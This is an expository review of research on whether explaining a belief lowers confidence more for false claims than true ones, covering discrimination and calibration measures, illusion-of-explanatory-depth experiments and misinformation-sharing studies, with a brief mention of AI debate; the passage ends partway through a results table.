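# Whether explanation prompts help people and language models tell true beliefs from false ones

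## The question, and how to measure a selective drop in confidence

An explanation prompt is an instruction to write out an explanation before, or between, judgments of confidence. Psychologists give these prompts to people, and AI researchers give them to language models, usually in the hope that explaining will reveal what the explainer does not know. People tend to rate their understanding of a mechanism lower after trying to explain it, an effect psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Whether explaining also helps them tell true beliefs from false ones is a separate question, and harder to test. In AI debate, a proposed way of checking AI systems, two systems argue for rival answers and a judge (a person or another model) picks one. The question matters there because an honest debater will sometimes have to defend a correct answer that sounds wrong.

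Suppose a woman believes, correctly, that leaving the refrigerator door open will warm a closed kitchen. She also believes, wrongly, that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun. The Earth is nearest in early January, and the tilt of its axis causes the seasons. An experimenter asks how confident she is in each belief, from 0 to 1. He then asks her for a mechanistic explanation of each, which is a step-by-step account of how causes produce the outcome, and asks for her confidence again.

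To explain the refrigerator, she would have to write that it moves heat from its inside to the coils at the back, that the motor adds some heat, and that with the door open all of this heat ends up in the same room. She may well get stuck at the coils. The seasons are easy to explain by distance from the sun, because it is hotter nearer a fire, and she may finish that paragraph more confident than she started. Or she may remember that Australians have Christmas in summer, realize that distance cannot be the cause, and give up the belief. The task does not guarantee either outcome.

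Across many people and beliefs, the experimenter could see a selective drop, in which confidence falls further for false claims than for true ones, or a uniform drop, in which it falls by about the same amount for both. Average confidence could also stay the same, though this may hide a rise for true claims and a fall for false ones. Or confidence could rise, which can also be a good result if true claims account for most of the rise. Finally, confidence could fall further for true claims than for false ones because the true ones are harder to explain, as the refrigerator example suggests.

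### Understanding, confidence and behaviour

Studies in this area measure three things, and a result about one does not carry over to the others. Self-rated understanding is a person's rating of how well she knows how something works. Confidence is the probability she assigns to a claim being correct. Behaviour is what she does with the claim, such as sharing it.

A fall in self-rated understanding is not by itself evidence of a fall in confidence. Most people who take aspirin for a headache could not explain how it works and would admit this if pressed, but they are still right to believe that it works. Self-ratings are also hard to interpret. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give the example of someone who rates her own memory from 1 to 10. If her rating is too high, she may be unaware of her mistakes, or she may dislike giving herself low marks. Distinguishing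 these explanations requires many items, each with a right answer and its own confidence rating, rather than one overall rating.

Sharing is an even less direct measure of belief. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, note that a person who shares a lot of false content may share a lot of everything. A prompt could make people share less without changing any of their beliefs.

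### Discrimination, calibration and response bias

Discrimination is how well confidence separates true claims from false ones, whatever its average level. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of claims that prove correct. If a person is well calibrated, about seven in ten of the claims they rate at 0.7 should be true. Either property can exist without the other. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes a model that returns slightly less than 0.5 for every negative example and slightly more than 0.5 for every positive one. It separates the two kinds perfectly but is badly calibrated, since everything it rates just above 0.5 is positive. Conversely, someone who answers 0.5 to every claim in a list where half are true is perfectly calibrated, but their answers don't distinguish the true claims from the false ones.

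The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. You draw one correct and one incorrect item at random and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence, and AUROC is how often you win. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The formula in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) counts a tie between the two confidences as half a win.

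The simplest measure of calibration is average confidence minus the share of claims that are true, and a positive difference is overconfidence. Papers on language models often use expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers group answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and average those gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

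The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and truth, where true counts as 1 and false as 0, so lower scores are better. Brier (1950) devised it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* for weather forecasters, who until then could often improve their scores by forecasting something other than what they expected. His version adds up the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it ranges from 0 to 2 and is double the single-outcome version used below.

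The Brier score is a problem here because it mixes calibration with discrimination. Fleming and Lau split it in the usual way, as the variance of the outcomes plus calibration error minus resolution (how much the share of correct answers differs between confidence levels). The split needs many claims at each level. Without them, we can't tell whether a change in the score comes from calibration or discrimination.

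Signal detection theory, which began in the study of perception, makes a related distinction between how well people tell two kinds of thing apart and how readily they say yes. The readiness is response bias. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, apply the theory to news, and their formulas carry over directly to claims. Let H be the share of true claims that a person accepts and FA (for "false alarm") the share of false claims that she accepts. Then

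d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, with 0.5 becoming 0. A higher d′ means better discrimination. A higher c means a stricter acceptance line: the person needs to find a claim more plausible before she will call it true.

In some experiments people judge how likely a given claim is to be true, while in others they answer a question first and then judge how likely their own answer is to be right. *Measuring metacognitive performance* separates these as type 1 and type 2 judgments, and researchers compute an AUROC for both. Fleming and Lau report that the type 2 AUROC depends on how well people do the task itself. If a prompt changes which questions someone gets right, her type 2 AUROC can change even if she has become no better at knowing when she is right.

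### Eight claims, worked through

Suppose a person holds four true claims at confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and four false ones at 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. There are sixteen ways to pair a true claim with a false one. The truth at 0.9 beats all four falsehoods. The one at 0.8 beats three and ties with one, for 3.5. The one at 0.7 beats three, and the one at 0.4 beats only the falsehood at 0.3. That makes 11.5 wins out of 16, an AUROC of 0.72. The squared gaps add up to 1.84 over the eight claims, so the Brier score is 0.23. (Answering 0.5 to everything would score 0.25, so she is not doing brilliantly.)

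Now she explains all eight, and her confidence in each falls by 0.2. Each truth still ranks above the same falsehoods, so AUROC stays at 0.72. The Brier score improves to 0.22.

Her Brier score improves because she was overconfident. Her average confidence was 0.625 but only half of the claims are true, an excess of 0.125. When every confidence falls by d, the new Brier score equals the old one, minus 2d times the excess, plus d². In this example d is 0.2, so the new score is 0.23 − 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.22. The change depends only on d and the excess, not on which claims are true. Any overconfident person would therefore improve her score by lowering every confidence by a small enough amount, even if she had learned nothing. Here, a drop of more than 0.25 would make the score worse.

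Suppose too that she accepts every claim in which her confidence is above 0.5. Before the drop she accepts three truths and two falsehoods, and afterwards two truths and one falsehood. She now rejects one more truth and one more falsehood, so she still sorts five of the eight claims correctly. Her d′ stays the same and only c changes. Anyone who knew about the drop could reverse its effect on her decisions by lowering the acceptance threshold from 0.5 to 0.3.

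If her confidence instead falls by 0.2 only on the false claims, AUROC rises to 0.91, the Brier score improves to 0.14, and she rejects one false claim without giving up any true ones.

| | Before | All claims fall by 0.2 | Only false claims fall by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence, true claims | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Mean confidence, false claims | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
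| Brier score | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Truths accepted (above 0.5) | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Falsehoods accepted (above 0.5) | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| d′ | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.35 |
| c | −0.34 | +0.34 | 0 |

A uniform drop in confidence can also improve people's calibration or Brier scores, so a study that finds explaining improved either measure has not shown that it improved their discrimination.

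The one-for-one exchange also depends on having equal numbers of true and false claims. In the example, the uniform drop leads her to stop believing a quarter of the truths and a quarter of the falsehoods. If nine claims in ten were true, she would lose nine truths for each falsehood she rejected. Guay and colleagues make this point about news, where true items far outnumber false ones, and conclude that an intervention which lowers belief in everything can do more harm than good. A study that asked only about false claims would count the same intervention as a success.

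More generally, *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) gives a proof that any change that keeps all the confidences in the same order leaves AUROC unchanged, though it may raise or lower the Brier score. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC for this reason. Language models' stated confidence is often on the wrong scale, and a measure that relied on the numbers themselves would combine that error with the model's ability to tell good answers from bad.

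The property fails when a drop creates ties. If every confidence in the example fell by 0.4 but could not go below zero, the truth at 0.4 and the falsehood at 0.3 would both become zero, and AUROC would fall to 0.69. A small fall in AUROC after a very large drop in confidence may therefore only reflect ratings reaching the bottom of the scale.

### Why a gap between mean ratings can mislead

Instead of using AUROC, many studies subtract the average rating of false items from the average rating of true items and test whether the gap has widened. Guay and colleagues recommend roughly this, along with examining each average separately. Some papers call the gap "discrimination", as *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* does, so readers who see that word in an abstract can't tell from it which measure was used.

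Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, argue that the gap is an unreliable measure. They use essay marking as an example. Higham moved from Canada, where an average essay gets about 70%, to Britain, where 70% is a first-class mark, and had to re-mark his first batch to bring the average down to about 62%. His opinion of the essays hadn't changed, only how he converted it into marks.

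Such a change can lower the two averages by different amounts and so widen the gap between them, as they show with a model. In the model, true and false headlines each produce a bell curve of felt truthfulness, with the two curves one standard deviation apart, and a person uses six cut-offs to turn that feeling into a rating from 1 to 7. When the cut-offs are spread evenly around the middle, true items average 4.50 and false items 3.50, a gap of 0.997. When the cut-offs move so that high ratings are harder to earn, true items fall by 1.75 to 2.75 and false items by 1.94 to 1.56, which widens the gap to 1.184. This looks like a selective drop, but the two curves have not moved, so the person tells true from false no better than before. In a third version, the person mostly uses the ends of the scale, and the gap is 2.180, more than double that in the first. The area under the ROC curve varies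 by only 0.019 across the three versions.

The eight claims behave the same way. Squaring every confidence, so that 0.9 becomes 0.81 and 0.5 becomes 0.25, lowers average confidence by 0.175 for true claims and 0.215 for false ones. This widens the gap between the averages from 0.15 to 0.19, but the claims stay in the same order, so AUROC is still 0.72. The gap can also mislead in the other direction, since cutting every confidence by a quarter shrinks it to 0.11, again with no change in AUROC. A selective drop in the averages is therefore a reason to compute AUROC, but it can't replace it.

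This has happened with real data. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022) had people rate the reliability of seven fake posts and two true ones before and after playing *Bad News*, an online game meant to teach players the tricks of misinformation. Ratings of both kinds fell, but those of the fake posts fell further, which the researchers took as a sign that the game's effect was fairly specific. Higham and colleagues reanalysed the ratings of the 1,216 participants. The area under the curve was 0.82 before the game and 0.83 after it, a difference well within chance. Response bias had clearly changed, as players had become more reluctant to call any post reliable.

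The critique looks decisive on the narrow question of whether people got better at telling true from false. Response bias still matters, though. Fleming and Lau remark that a bias-free measure is an advantage only where there is good reason to exclude bias. If people become harder to convince of anything, that change is important to anyone trying to persuade them. A study should report response bias and the ability to tell true from false as separate measures.

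### An experiment that would answer the question

The claims would need to be about mechanisms and have known answers, and half would need to be true. Their plausibility would also need to vary independently of their truth. A ready-made list of facts and myths is least likely to meet this last requirement. A separate group of people would rate how plausible each claim sounds, and the experimenter would pick equal numbers of four kinds: truths that sound right, truths that sound wrong (an open refrigerator warms the room), falsehoods that sound right (the seasons come from changes in Earth's distance from the sun) and falsehoods that sound wrong.

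Without that step, a prompt that only lowered confidence in implausible claims could appear to detect false ones. Suppose two of ten true claims and seven of ten false claims sound wrong, and explaining only lowers confidence in each claim that sounds wrong by 0.2. Average confidence would fall by 0.04 for the true claims and 0.14 for the false ones. AUROC would probably improve as well, so switching measures would not expose the problem. Yet confidence in the two counterintuitive truths, correct claims that most people find less plausible than a false alternative, would fall by the full 0.2.

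Each person would rate her confidence in every claim twice. Between the ratings, a random half of the participants would answer an explanation prompt, and the other half would spend the same time writing about something unrelated. The second group is needed because rating claims twice can itself change people's ratings. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) lists an earlier experiment on the game in which the control group also became significantly stricter between the first rating and the second. A third group could list reasons for believing each claim instead of explaining the mechanism, to test whether mechanistic explanation has an effect that ordinary arguing does not.

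If the claims differ between the first and second rating, half of the participants should rate the two sets in the opposite order. Iyengar, Gupta and Priya (2022) found that the game *Bad News* improved discrimination between true and false headlines among 1,002 Indian participants, but everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues ran the same test on 150 people of Indian nationality, swapped the sets for about half of them, and found no significant change in discrimination or response bias.

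They also point to a problem with the game's first evaluation, where the true headlines had received so much coverage that their ratings started near the top of the scale. Using truths that everybody knows would be the same mistake here. No prompt will lower confidence in those, so a drop in confidence in the false claims would seem selective even if the prompt only encouraged general doubt.

AUROC is also coarse when there are few claims. Both of those Indian studies used two true headlines and six false ones, which gives only twelve true-false pairs, so reversing the order of one pair changes a person's AUROC by about 0.08. Twenty true and twenty false claims would give four hundred pairs, but few people will write forty explanations in one sitting. The experimenter could instead have each participant explain a few claims chosen at random and pool the results.

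The main result would be the change in AUROC among people who explained minus the change among people who did not, followed by the raw change in confidence for each of the four kinds of claim. AUROC should also be calculated separately for truths that sound wrong against falsehoods that sound right. This AUROC would very likely start below 0.5, meaning that people were more confident in the falsehoods than in the truths. A uniform drop in confidence would leave it unchanged, while a prompt that helps people recognise counterintuitive truths would have to raise it.

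## Experiments in which people explain a mechanism and rate themselves again

Most experiments with explanation prompts measure self-rated understanding. Participants rate how well they understand a device such as a zipper or a toilet, explain how it works, and rate themselves again. These experiments can't show whether explaining lowers ratings more for false beliefs than for true ones, because participants rate their understanding of a device rather than a claim. But they show how far a drop in ratings spreads and what influences it, which affects what experimenters should expect with claims that are true or false.

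### The original procedure

Rozenblit and Keil ran the first of these experiments in 2002 and named the effect the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants first learned to use a scale from 1 to 7 through examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. The examples were three accounts of a crossbow, worth a 1, a 4 and a 7, according to Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*. Participants then rated how well they understood each of 48 items, such as a can opener. They wrote step-by-step causal accounts of how four of the items worked, rating each item again after explaining it.

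Participants then answered a diagnostic question that required knowledge of the mechanism. Those who had explained a cylinder lock, for example, had to say how to pick one. They rated themselves again, read an expert's explanation, and then rated their earlier understanding in light of it. Later studies usually drop these last stages and compare only the ratings from just before and just after participants give their own explanation. This is unfortunate because the diagnostic question has a right answer, so experimenters can use it to check the ratings.

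Rozenblit and Keil found that ratings fell much less, or hardly at all, for facts such as national capitals, for film plots, and for procedures such as cooking pasta. One likely reason is that people can test themselves on these before they give the first rating. They can try to recall the capital of Peru, or run through the steps of a recipe they have cooked. But few people have ever tried to explain how a zipper works, and they wouldn't discover that they can't just by using one every day.

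People may also overrate their understanding of devices because it is easy to mistake knowing what a device does for knowing how it works. Rozenblit and Keil also found higher first ratings for devices that show more of their parts, which suggests that people confuse seeing the parts with understanding them. But Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, point out that those devices also tend to have fewer parts in total, so people may rate them higher because they are easier to understand.

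Later work shows a less clear division between mechanisms and other subjects. Meyers (2024), in *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a thesis with six preregistered experiments, found the illusion for familiar film plots but not for common procedures. Roeder (2016), in *The Disparity Between What We Know and How We Communicate*, found it for difficult explanations but not for easy ones. Difficulty may matter more than subject. If so, explaining should reduce confidence most when a claim is hard to explain, even if the claim is true but has a complicated mechanism, like the one about the refrigerator.

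### Whether ratings fall most where people know least

Many people don't know how everyday mechanisms work. Zemla and Corral report that in Lawson's 2006 study of bicycles, most participants could not accurately draw or identify the positions of the pedals, chain and frame, and many of those who failed were experts. This shows that high ratings can be wrong, but not that ratings fall furthest for the people who know least. To test that, an experimenter has to score each explanation and compare the score with the change in rating.

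Wilson and Marsh (2023), in *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation*, had 51 undergraduates explain five devices. The students' average ratings of their own understanding fell from 4.23 to 3.54. Coders counted the causal links in each explanation, where one part acts on another. Ratings tended to fall more when an explanation had fewer links and when its writer thought it was incomplete. How accurate the writers thought their explanations were did not predict the fall once perceived completeness was taken into account.

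The coders counted causal links whether or not they were correct. Someone who wrote a long but entirely wrong explanation of how a toilet works would therefore score well and, going by these results, would tend to keep her high self-rating. The mistaken belief about the seasons has the same advantage because its explanation is short and seems complete. If ratings fall because an explanation feels incomplete, explaining could lower people's confidence in a complicated true belief without affecting their confidence in a simple false one.

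The students also varied a lot around these averages. After explaining a zipper, 65% lowered their rating and 16% raised it. After explaining a flush toilet, 39% lowered their rating and 31% raised it.

Meyers's thesis comes closer to measuring actual ignorance. He used ChatGPT to grade the explanations and found that ratings fell further when there was a larger gap between how well people had thought they understood an item and how well they explained it. The correlation held only for the items they had explained. It is good evidence that people notice something about their own performance, but the first rating is used to calculate both the gap and the fall. A person who carelessly clicks 7 at the start will have a large gap and probably a large fall, even if writing the explanation taught her nothing, so some correlation would appear for that reason alone.

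To find out who shows the largest illusion, Gaviria and Corredor asked 255 college students about events in their country's history. Some students did a demanding memory task while making their first ratings, but this had no direct effect on the illusion. In an exploratory analysis, the illusion was larger among students who did worse on the memory tasks and smaller among those who reasoned more analytically. The students who did worse on the memory tasks may have known less history, or may only have given their first ratings with less thought.

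### When ratings fall for items that people never explained

The usual account of the illusion is that writing an explanation exposes the gaps in it. If so, explaining how a zipper works should lower a person's rating for zippers but not for snow. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) doubted this because they had earlier found that explaining unrelated things made people more receptive to economists. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports the three preregistered experiments they ran to test it.

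In the first experiment, 240 people recruited online rated their understanding of six devices: a zipper, a speedometer, a piano key, a helicopter, a sewing machine and a quartz watch. Each person explained one device and then rated all six again. The average rating fell from 3.99 to 3.60 for the device they had explained, and from 3.99 to 3.45 for the other five. Participants also rated how similar the devices were, and ratings of the unexplained devices fell no more for those similar to the explained one.

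The second experiment added a control group who typed out a paragraph describing a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The third kept this group but replaced four of the devices with items from other fields: how snow forms, how earthquakes occur, how trade with China affects the average American, and how legal immigration affects the job market. The last column of the table shows the fall in ratings after subtracting the control group's fall.

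| | First rating | Second rating | Fall | Fall beyond copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, item explained | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Experiment 2, other five items | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Experiment 2, copied a text | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 | |
| Experiment 3, item explained | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Experiment 3, other five items | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Experiment 3, copied a text | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 | |

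In the third experiment, explaining something lowered people's ratings of it by only 0.06 more than copying out a description of a bedroom did.

Ratings also fell for items people had not explained, and it is unclear whether explaining an item adds anything to the fall. Meyers and colleagues warn against reading the data as showing that explaining a different item lowers a rating more than explaining the item itself. Each person explained only one item, and the results varied by item: ratings of some fell further when people explained that same item, and ratings of others fell further when they explained a different one. In the third experiment, people who explained a speedometer rated their understanding of speedometers higher afterwards and their understanding of everything else lower. The same happened with snow.

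Uneven dropout is another reason for caution. More people completed the copying task than the explanation task (172 against 156 in the second experiment, 145 against 119 in the third), so some of those assigned to explain probably gave up. If those who quit were less inclined to examine themselves, the measured effect of explaining would be too large. Meyers and colleagues answer that the effects were smaller in the third experiment, where more people seem to have quit. Participants may also have guessed what the experimenters wanted, since all six items appeared again on one page, but it is hard to see what guess would lead them to raise their ratings of speedometers and lower the rest.

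Wilson ran a similar experiment before learning of this one. The analysis covered 69 students who rated twelve devices, explained six, and rated each of those again straight afterwards. They then rated the other six again one at a time, rather than on a single page, which Wilson thought would encourage people to compare the items. Ratings of the unexplained devices still fell, and by significantly more than those of the explained ones.

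Wilson takes this to confirm that ratings fall more for unexplained devices, but the order of the ratings could also have produced the difference. Participants always rated the unexplained devices last, after struggling through six explanations, whereas they rated the first explained device again after only one. The experiment also had no group that explained nothing, so it can't show how much ratings would have fallen without explanations.

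In a second experiment, Wilson brought 133 students back about a week after they had explained some devices. Their ratings of how well they understood those devices had risen slightly but were still below where they had started. The students also rated their understanding of six new devices about as low. This could mean that explaining some devices makes people more modest about their understanding in general, and that the effect lasts a week. But the new devices, which included air conditioners and humidifiers, could also just be hard to understand. The experiment can't rule this out because nobody rated the new devices without first explaining others.

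Roeder and Nelson had already reported spillover in an unpublished 2015 manuscript, which Meyers and colleagues discovered after finishing their own work. For example, explaining how a national flat tax might work lowered people's ratings of how well they understood merit pay for teachers. Roeder and Nelson's experiments gave mixed results on whether ratings fell more after people explained the same item or a different one, and they also lacked a group that explained nothing.

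They found that explaining how to boil an egg could lower ratings of other things by a similar amount. This is difficult to account for if a feeling of failure is what spreads, because hardly anyone fails to explain how to boil an egg. By contrast, Meyers found in his thesis that the illusion disappeared altogether when he added common procedures to his earlier design. Nobody has yet reconciled the two findings.

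The thesis concludes that failing to explain something makes people notice the gaps in their knowledge of it and temporarily makes them feel less knowledgeable about most other things. Wilson's analysis of explanation quality fits this conclusion. Students who wrote fewer causal links lowered their ratings further for the devices they had explained, but the quality of their explanations did not significantly predict how their other ratings changed.

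### What spillover suggests about true and false beliefs

Trying to explain a zipper doesn't test a person's beliefs about snow, so if she then lowers her rating for snow, it can't be because she found a mistake in those beliefs. If confidence in claims behaves the same way, a person who struggles to explain the seasons will also become less sure of her beliefs about the refrigerator, with no better idea of which belief is false. Spillover therefore suggests a uniform drop in confidence across true and false beliefs.

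A drop in self-ratings after explaining doesn't prove that people got better at telling true beliefs from false ones, because nobody in these experiments judged whether anything was true, and people can doubt their understanding of aspirin without doubting that it works. A general loss of confidence might also be uneven. If confidence fell most for beliefs people already held weakly, and those beliefs were more often false, average confidence would fall more for false beliefs than for true ones without any improvement in AUROC.

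The two-effects account also allows that explaining an item raises its rating when the explanation goes well and lowers it when the explanation goes badly, even if explaining produces no extra fall on average. The students who became more confident about toilets and the participants who became more confident about speedometers may be examples of such rises. This pattern would help people tell true beliefs from false ones if explanations go better for true beliefs. So far, though, the evidence links the size of the fall to how complete the explanation is and how it compares with the person's first rating, and an explanation of a false belief can be complete and measure up to that rating.

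An experimenter could measure the two effects separately by having each participant explain only half the claims and re-rate all of them. The general effect would show up in the ratings of the unexplained claims, but measuring it properly would still require a control group. If the experimenter only compared explained with unexplained claims in the same people, the general effect would cancel out, and explaining might appear to do nothing.

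### Rating twice, and reading the scale differently

Explaining does not cause all of the fall in ratings. In the second experiment by Meyers and colleagues, people who only copied a text lowered their ratings by about half as much as people who explained something. Ratings of this kind tend to be highest the first time people give them. Participants may also take the repeated question as a hint that their first answer was too generous. In experiments without a control group, including Wilson's and the first one by Meyers and colleagues, the estimated effect of explaining includes this part of the fall.

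But rating twice can't account for the whole drop. People who explained something lowered their ratings more than people who copied. Ratings of common procedures also hardly fall, even though people rate those twice too. And in earlier studies that had control groups, the control groups' ratings usually didn't fall, though Meyers and colleagues didn't want to rely on those studies because their designs were so different.

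A more troublesome possibility is that explaining changes what people take "understanding" to mean. Someone who rates her understanding of ballpoint pens as 6 may mean that she knows how to use one. When the experimenter asks for a causal chain, she realises that the question was about how the ink and rolling ball work, and she lowers her rating to 3. Her rating has changed because she interprets the question differently, even though she has learned nothing new about her own knowledge.

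Zemla and Corral tested a version of this without asking people for explanations. They showed 329 undergraduates pictures of 41 devices and asked them to rate how well they understood how each one worked. Half saw the whole device, and half saw it with its parts exposed, such as a stapler in six pieces or a car with its hood open. The average rating was 5.37 for whole devices and 4.22 for exposed ones. Ratings were higher for the whole version of every device except the spray bottle, where there was almost no difference. The average gap of 1.15 points is more than twice the largest drop in the three experiments by Meyers and colleagues.

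In a second experiment, without pictures, participants answered true-or-false questions about either mechanisms or functions and weren't told whether their answers were right. Those who got questions about mechanisms rated their understanding of devices lower. Both results fit the idea that people switch from one meaning of "understand" to another, but they don't rule out that people became aware of real gaps in their knowledge. A person looking at six pieces of a stapler may notice that she doesn't know what two of them are for, and a few hard questions about mechanisms may discourage her in the same way as a failed explanation.

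Meyers and colleagues left "understanding" undefined in their first experiment. In their second, participants read before both ratings that understanding meant being able to say how each step causes the next, from start to finish. The devices were the same, but the average first rating was 3.47, compared with 3.99 in the first experiment. The experiments had different participants, so the comparison is rough, but the definition may have lowered ratings by more than explaining did. Ratings still fell after participants gave their explanations. They also fell in Wilson's experiment, where participants had learned the scale from worked examples. Rozenblit and Keil also found the illusion for natural phenomena such as earthquakes and tides, which have no function for people to confuse with the mechanism.

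A change in how people read the scale therefore probably explains part of the effect, including part of the spillover, but is unlikely to explain all of it. Once a person has decided that "understanding" means a full causal chain, she will apply that stricter standard to every item on the list. This part of the effect might well vanish if the experimenter asked about truth instead, because trying to explain a zipper doesn't change the meaning of a question like "How likely is it that an open refrigerator warms the kitchen?"

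### Whether belief follows understanding

The best-known attempt to connect explaining with belief is *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013). The researchers suspected that people hold extreme views on policies partly because they overestimate how well they understand them. They asked 198 Americans about six policies, including a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, a national flat tax and a higher retirement age. Participants rated their understanding of all six, explained how two of them would work, and rated those two again.

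Average understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on the 7-point scale. The researchers measured extremity as the distance, from 0 to 3, between a person's position and the middle of a scale running from strongly against to strongly in favour. Among the 87 people who stated their positions both before and after explaining, extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. The other participants, who stated their positions only afterwards and so had no earlier answer to move away from, averaged 1.19.

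People whose self-rated understanding fell further afterwards held less extreme positions and were less certain of them. Fernbach and colleagues conclude that explaining made people uncertain and that the uncertainty made them more moderate. This is plausible, but they asked about certainty only after the explanation, so they could show that less certain people were more moderate but not that anyone's certainty had fallen.

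Their second experiment compared explaining a mechanism with listing reasons. Of the 112 people in the analysis, 47 explained how two policies worked and 65 gave reasons for their positions on them. Explaining lowered people's ratings of their own understanding and made their positions less extreme. Listing reasons lowered the ratings slightly, mostly among people who couldn't think of any reasons, and did not change how extreme the positions were. The researchers suggest that a reason can rest on a value, hearsay or a general principle, so people can give one without discovering how little they know.

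In the third experiment, people received a 20-cent bonus, which they could keep, turn down, or donate to a group campaigning for or against the policy. Among those who started with the strongest views, people who had listed reasons were more likely to donate than people who had explained the mechanism. Everyone did one task or the other, so explaining may have discouraged donations, or listing reasons may have encouraged them.

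Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, ran two preregistered replications of the second experiment, with 306 and 405 people, and one of the third, with 343. People again reported understanding the policies less well after explaining them, but their positions were no less extreme, and none of the key effects reached statistical significance. Crawford and Ruscio did confirm the older finding that justifying a belief strengthens it, which makes the second reading of the donation experiment more likely.

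In a further replication, Walker and colleagues reported in 2023 that positions were more extreme, not less, when people articulated their understanding of a policy. FORRT, an organisation that catalogues replications, records this study and Crawford and Ruscio's as failures to replicate the original.

In 2022, Vives and Sloman, who had worked on the 2013 experiments, correctly noted that several teams, including Crawford and Ruscio, had replicated the effect of explaining on people's sense of understanding. This makes the failed replications informative. Across a combined 1,054 people, asking for an explanation lowered self-rated understanding but did not detectably change the positions that were supposed to depend on it. The replications deserve more weight than the original experiments because they had much larger samples and analyses fixed in advance. On the present evidence, a fall in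 self-rated understanding is a poor guide to whether people have changed their minds.

Factual beliefs might respond differently from policy views. Someone can support a carbon cap because she thinks polluters ought to pay, and failing to explain how permits are traded gives her no reason to stop thinking so. Her belief about the seasons may depend more directly on her explanation for it, in which case she might give up the belief if she found she couldn't explain it. Or she may believe what she was taught at school and have never relied on an explanation. We can't determine which is true from experiments on policies.

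Even if the original result had held up, it would not have shown whether explaining a policy made everyone a little less sure or moderated only the people who were wrong about how the policy works. The researchers counted a move towards the middle of the scale as moderation, and average extremity would fall in either case. They had no correct answer to score positions against, because whether to adopt a flat tax depends partly on what people value.

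## Experiments with claims known to be true or false

Most news headlines, unlike opinions on policy, are either true or false, so experiments on misinformation come closest to testing whether explaining lowers belief in false claims more than in true ones. Their main weakness is that many measure whether people would share a headline rather than whether they believe it.

### Explaining how you know

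*Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false* (Fazio, 2020) recruited 501 Americans online and showed them 24 political headlines laid out like Facebook posts. Half were true headlines from outlets such as the *New York Times*, and half were false headlines from disreputable websites. Participants rated how likely they would be to share each one, from 1 (not at all likely) to 6 (extremely likely). Before each rating, 241 of them had to respond to the instruction "Please explain how you know that the headline is true or false." The other 260 only gave the rating. Earlier in the session, all participants had seen half of the headlines and rated how interested they were in reading the stories.

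| Average intention to share | No prompt | Explained first |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines | 2.17 | 2.20 |
| False headlines | 2.11 | 1.79 |
| False headlines, new | 2.16 | 1.74 |
| False headlines, seen earlier | 2.07 | 1.85 |

Explaining lowered the average for false headlines by 0.32 and made no real difference to the average for true ones. The percentage of people likely to share at least one false headline fell from 57% to 39%.

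The drop in sharing was selective. Without the prompt, people were about equally willing to share true and false headlines, so if the prompt had only made them more reluctant to share anything, both averages should have fallen by about the same amount. Dropout isn't much of a concern, since only 12 people quit the explanation group and 5 quit the other.

It is less clear that Fazio's prompt changed anyone's beliefs. People who weren't prompted were almost as willing to share false headlines as true ones, but they probably didn't find them equally believable. According to a common account described in *Exploring Lightweight Interventions at Posting Time to Reduce the Sharing of Misinformation* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), people are generally good at judging accuracy, but when they decide what to share they care more about other things, such as how others will react. If that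 is right, the prompt may only have reminded people of doubts they already had, and the AUROC of their beliefs could have been the same in both groups.

Fazio suggests that explaining may have led people to consult what they knew, slowed them down, or made them care more about accuracy. The comparison group wrote nothing and answered no question about truth, so her experiment could not separate these effects, and any one of them could account for the whole difference.

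### Separating the explanation from the question about accuracy

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues showed 1,668 participants up to ten headlines each and asked whether they would share them, counting "maybe" as half a yes. One group answered only that question. A second group first judged whether each headline was accurate and said how confident they were. A third group did this and also wrote down their reasons, and a fourth worked through a checklist of possible reasons as well.

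| Step added | Compared with | Sharing of true headlines | Sharing of false headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging accuracy | No extra step | −18% | −37% |
| Writing reasons | Judging accuracy | −14% | −27% |
| Checklist of reasons | Writing reasons | −18% | −17% |

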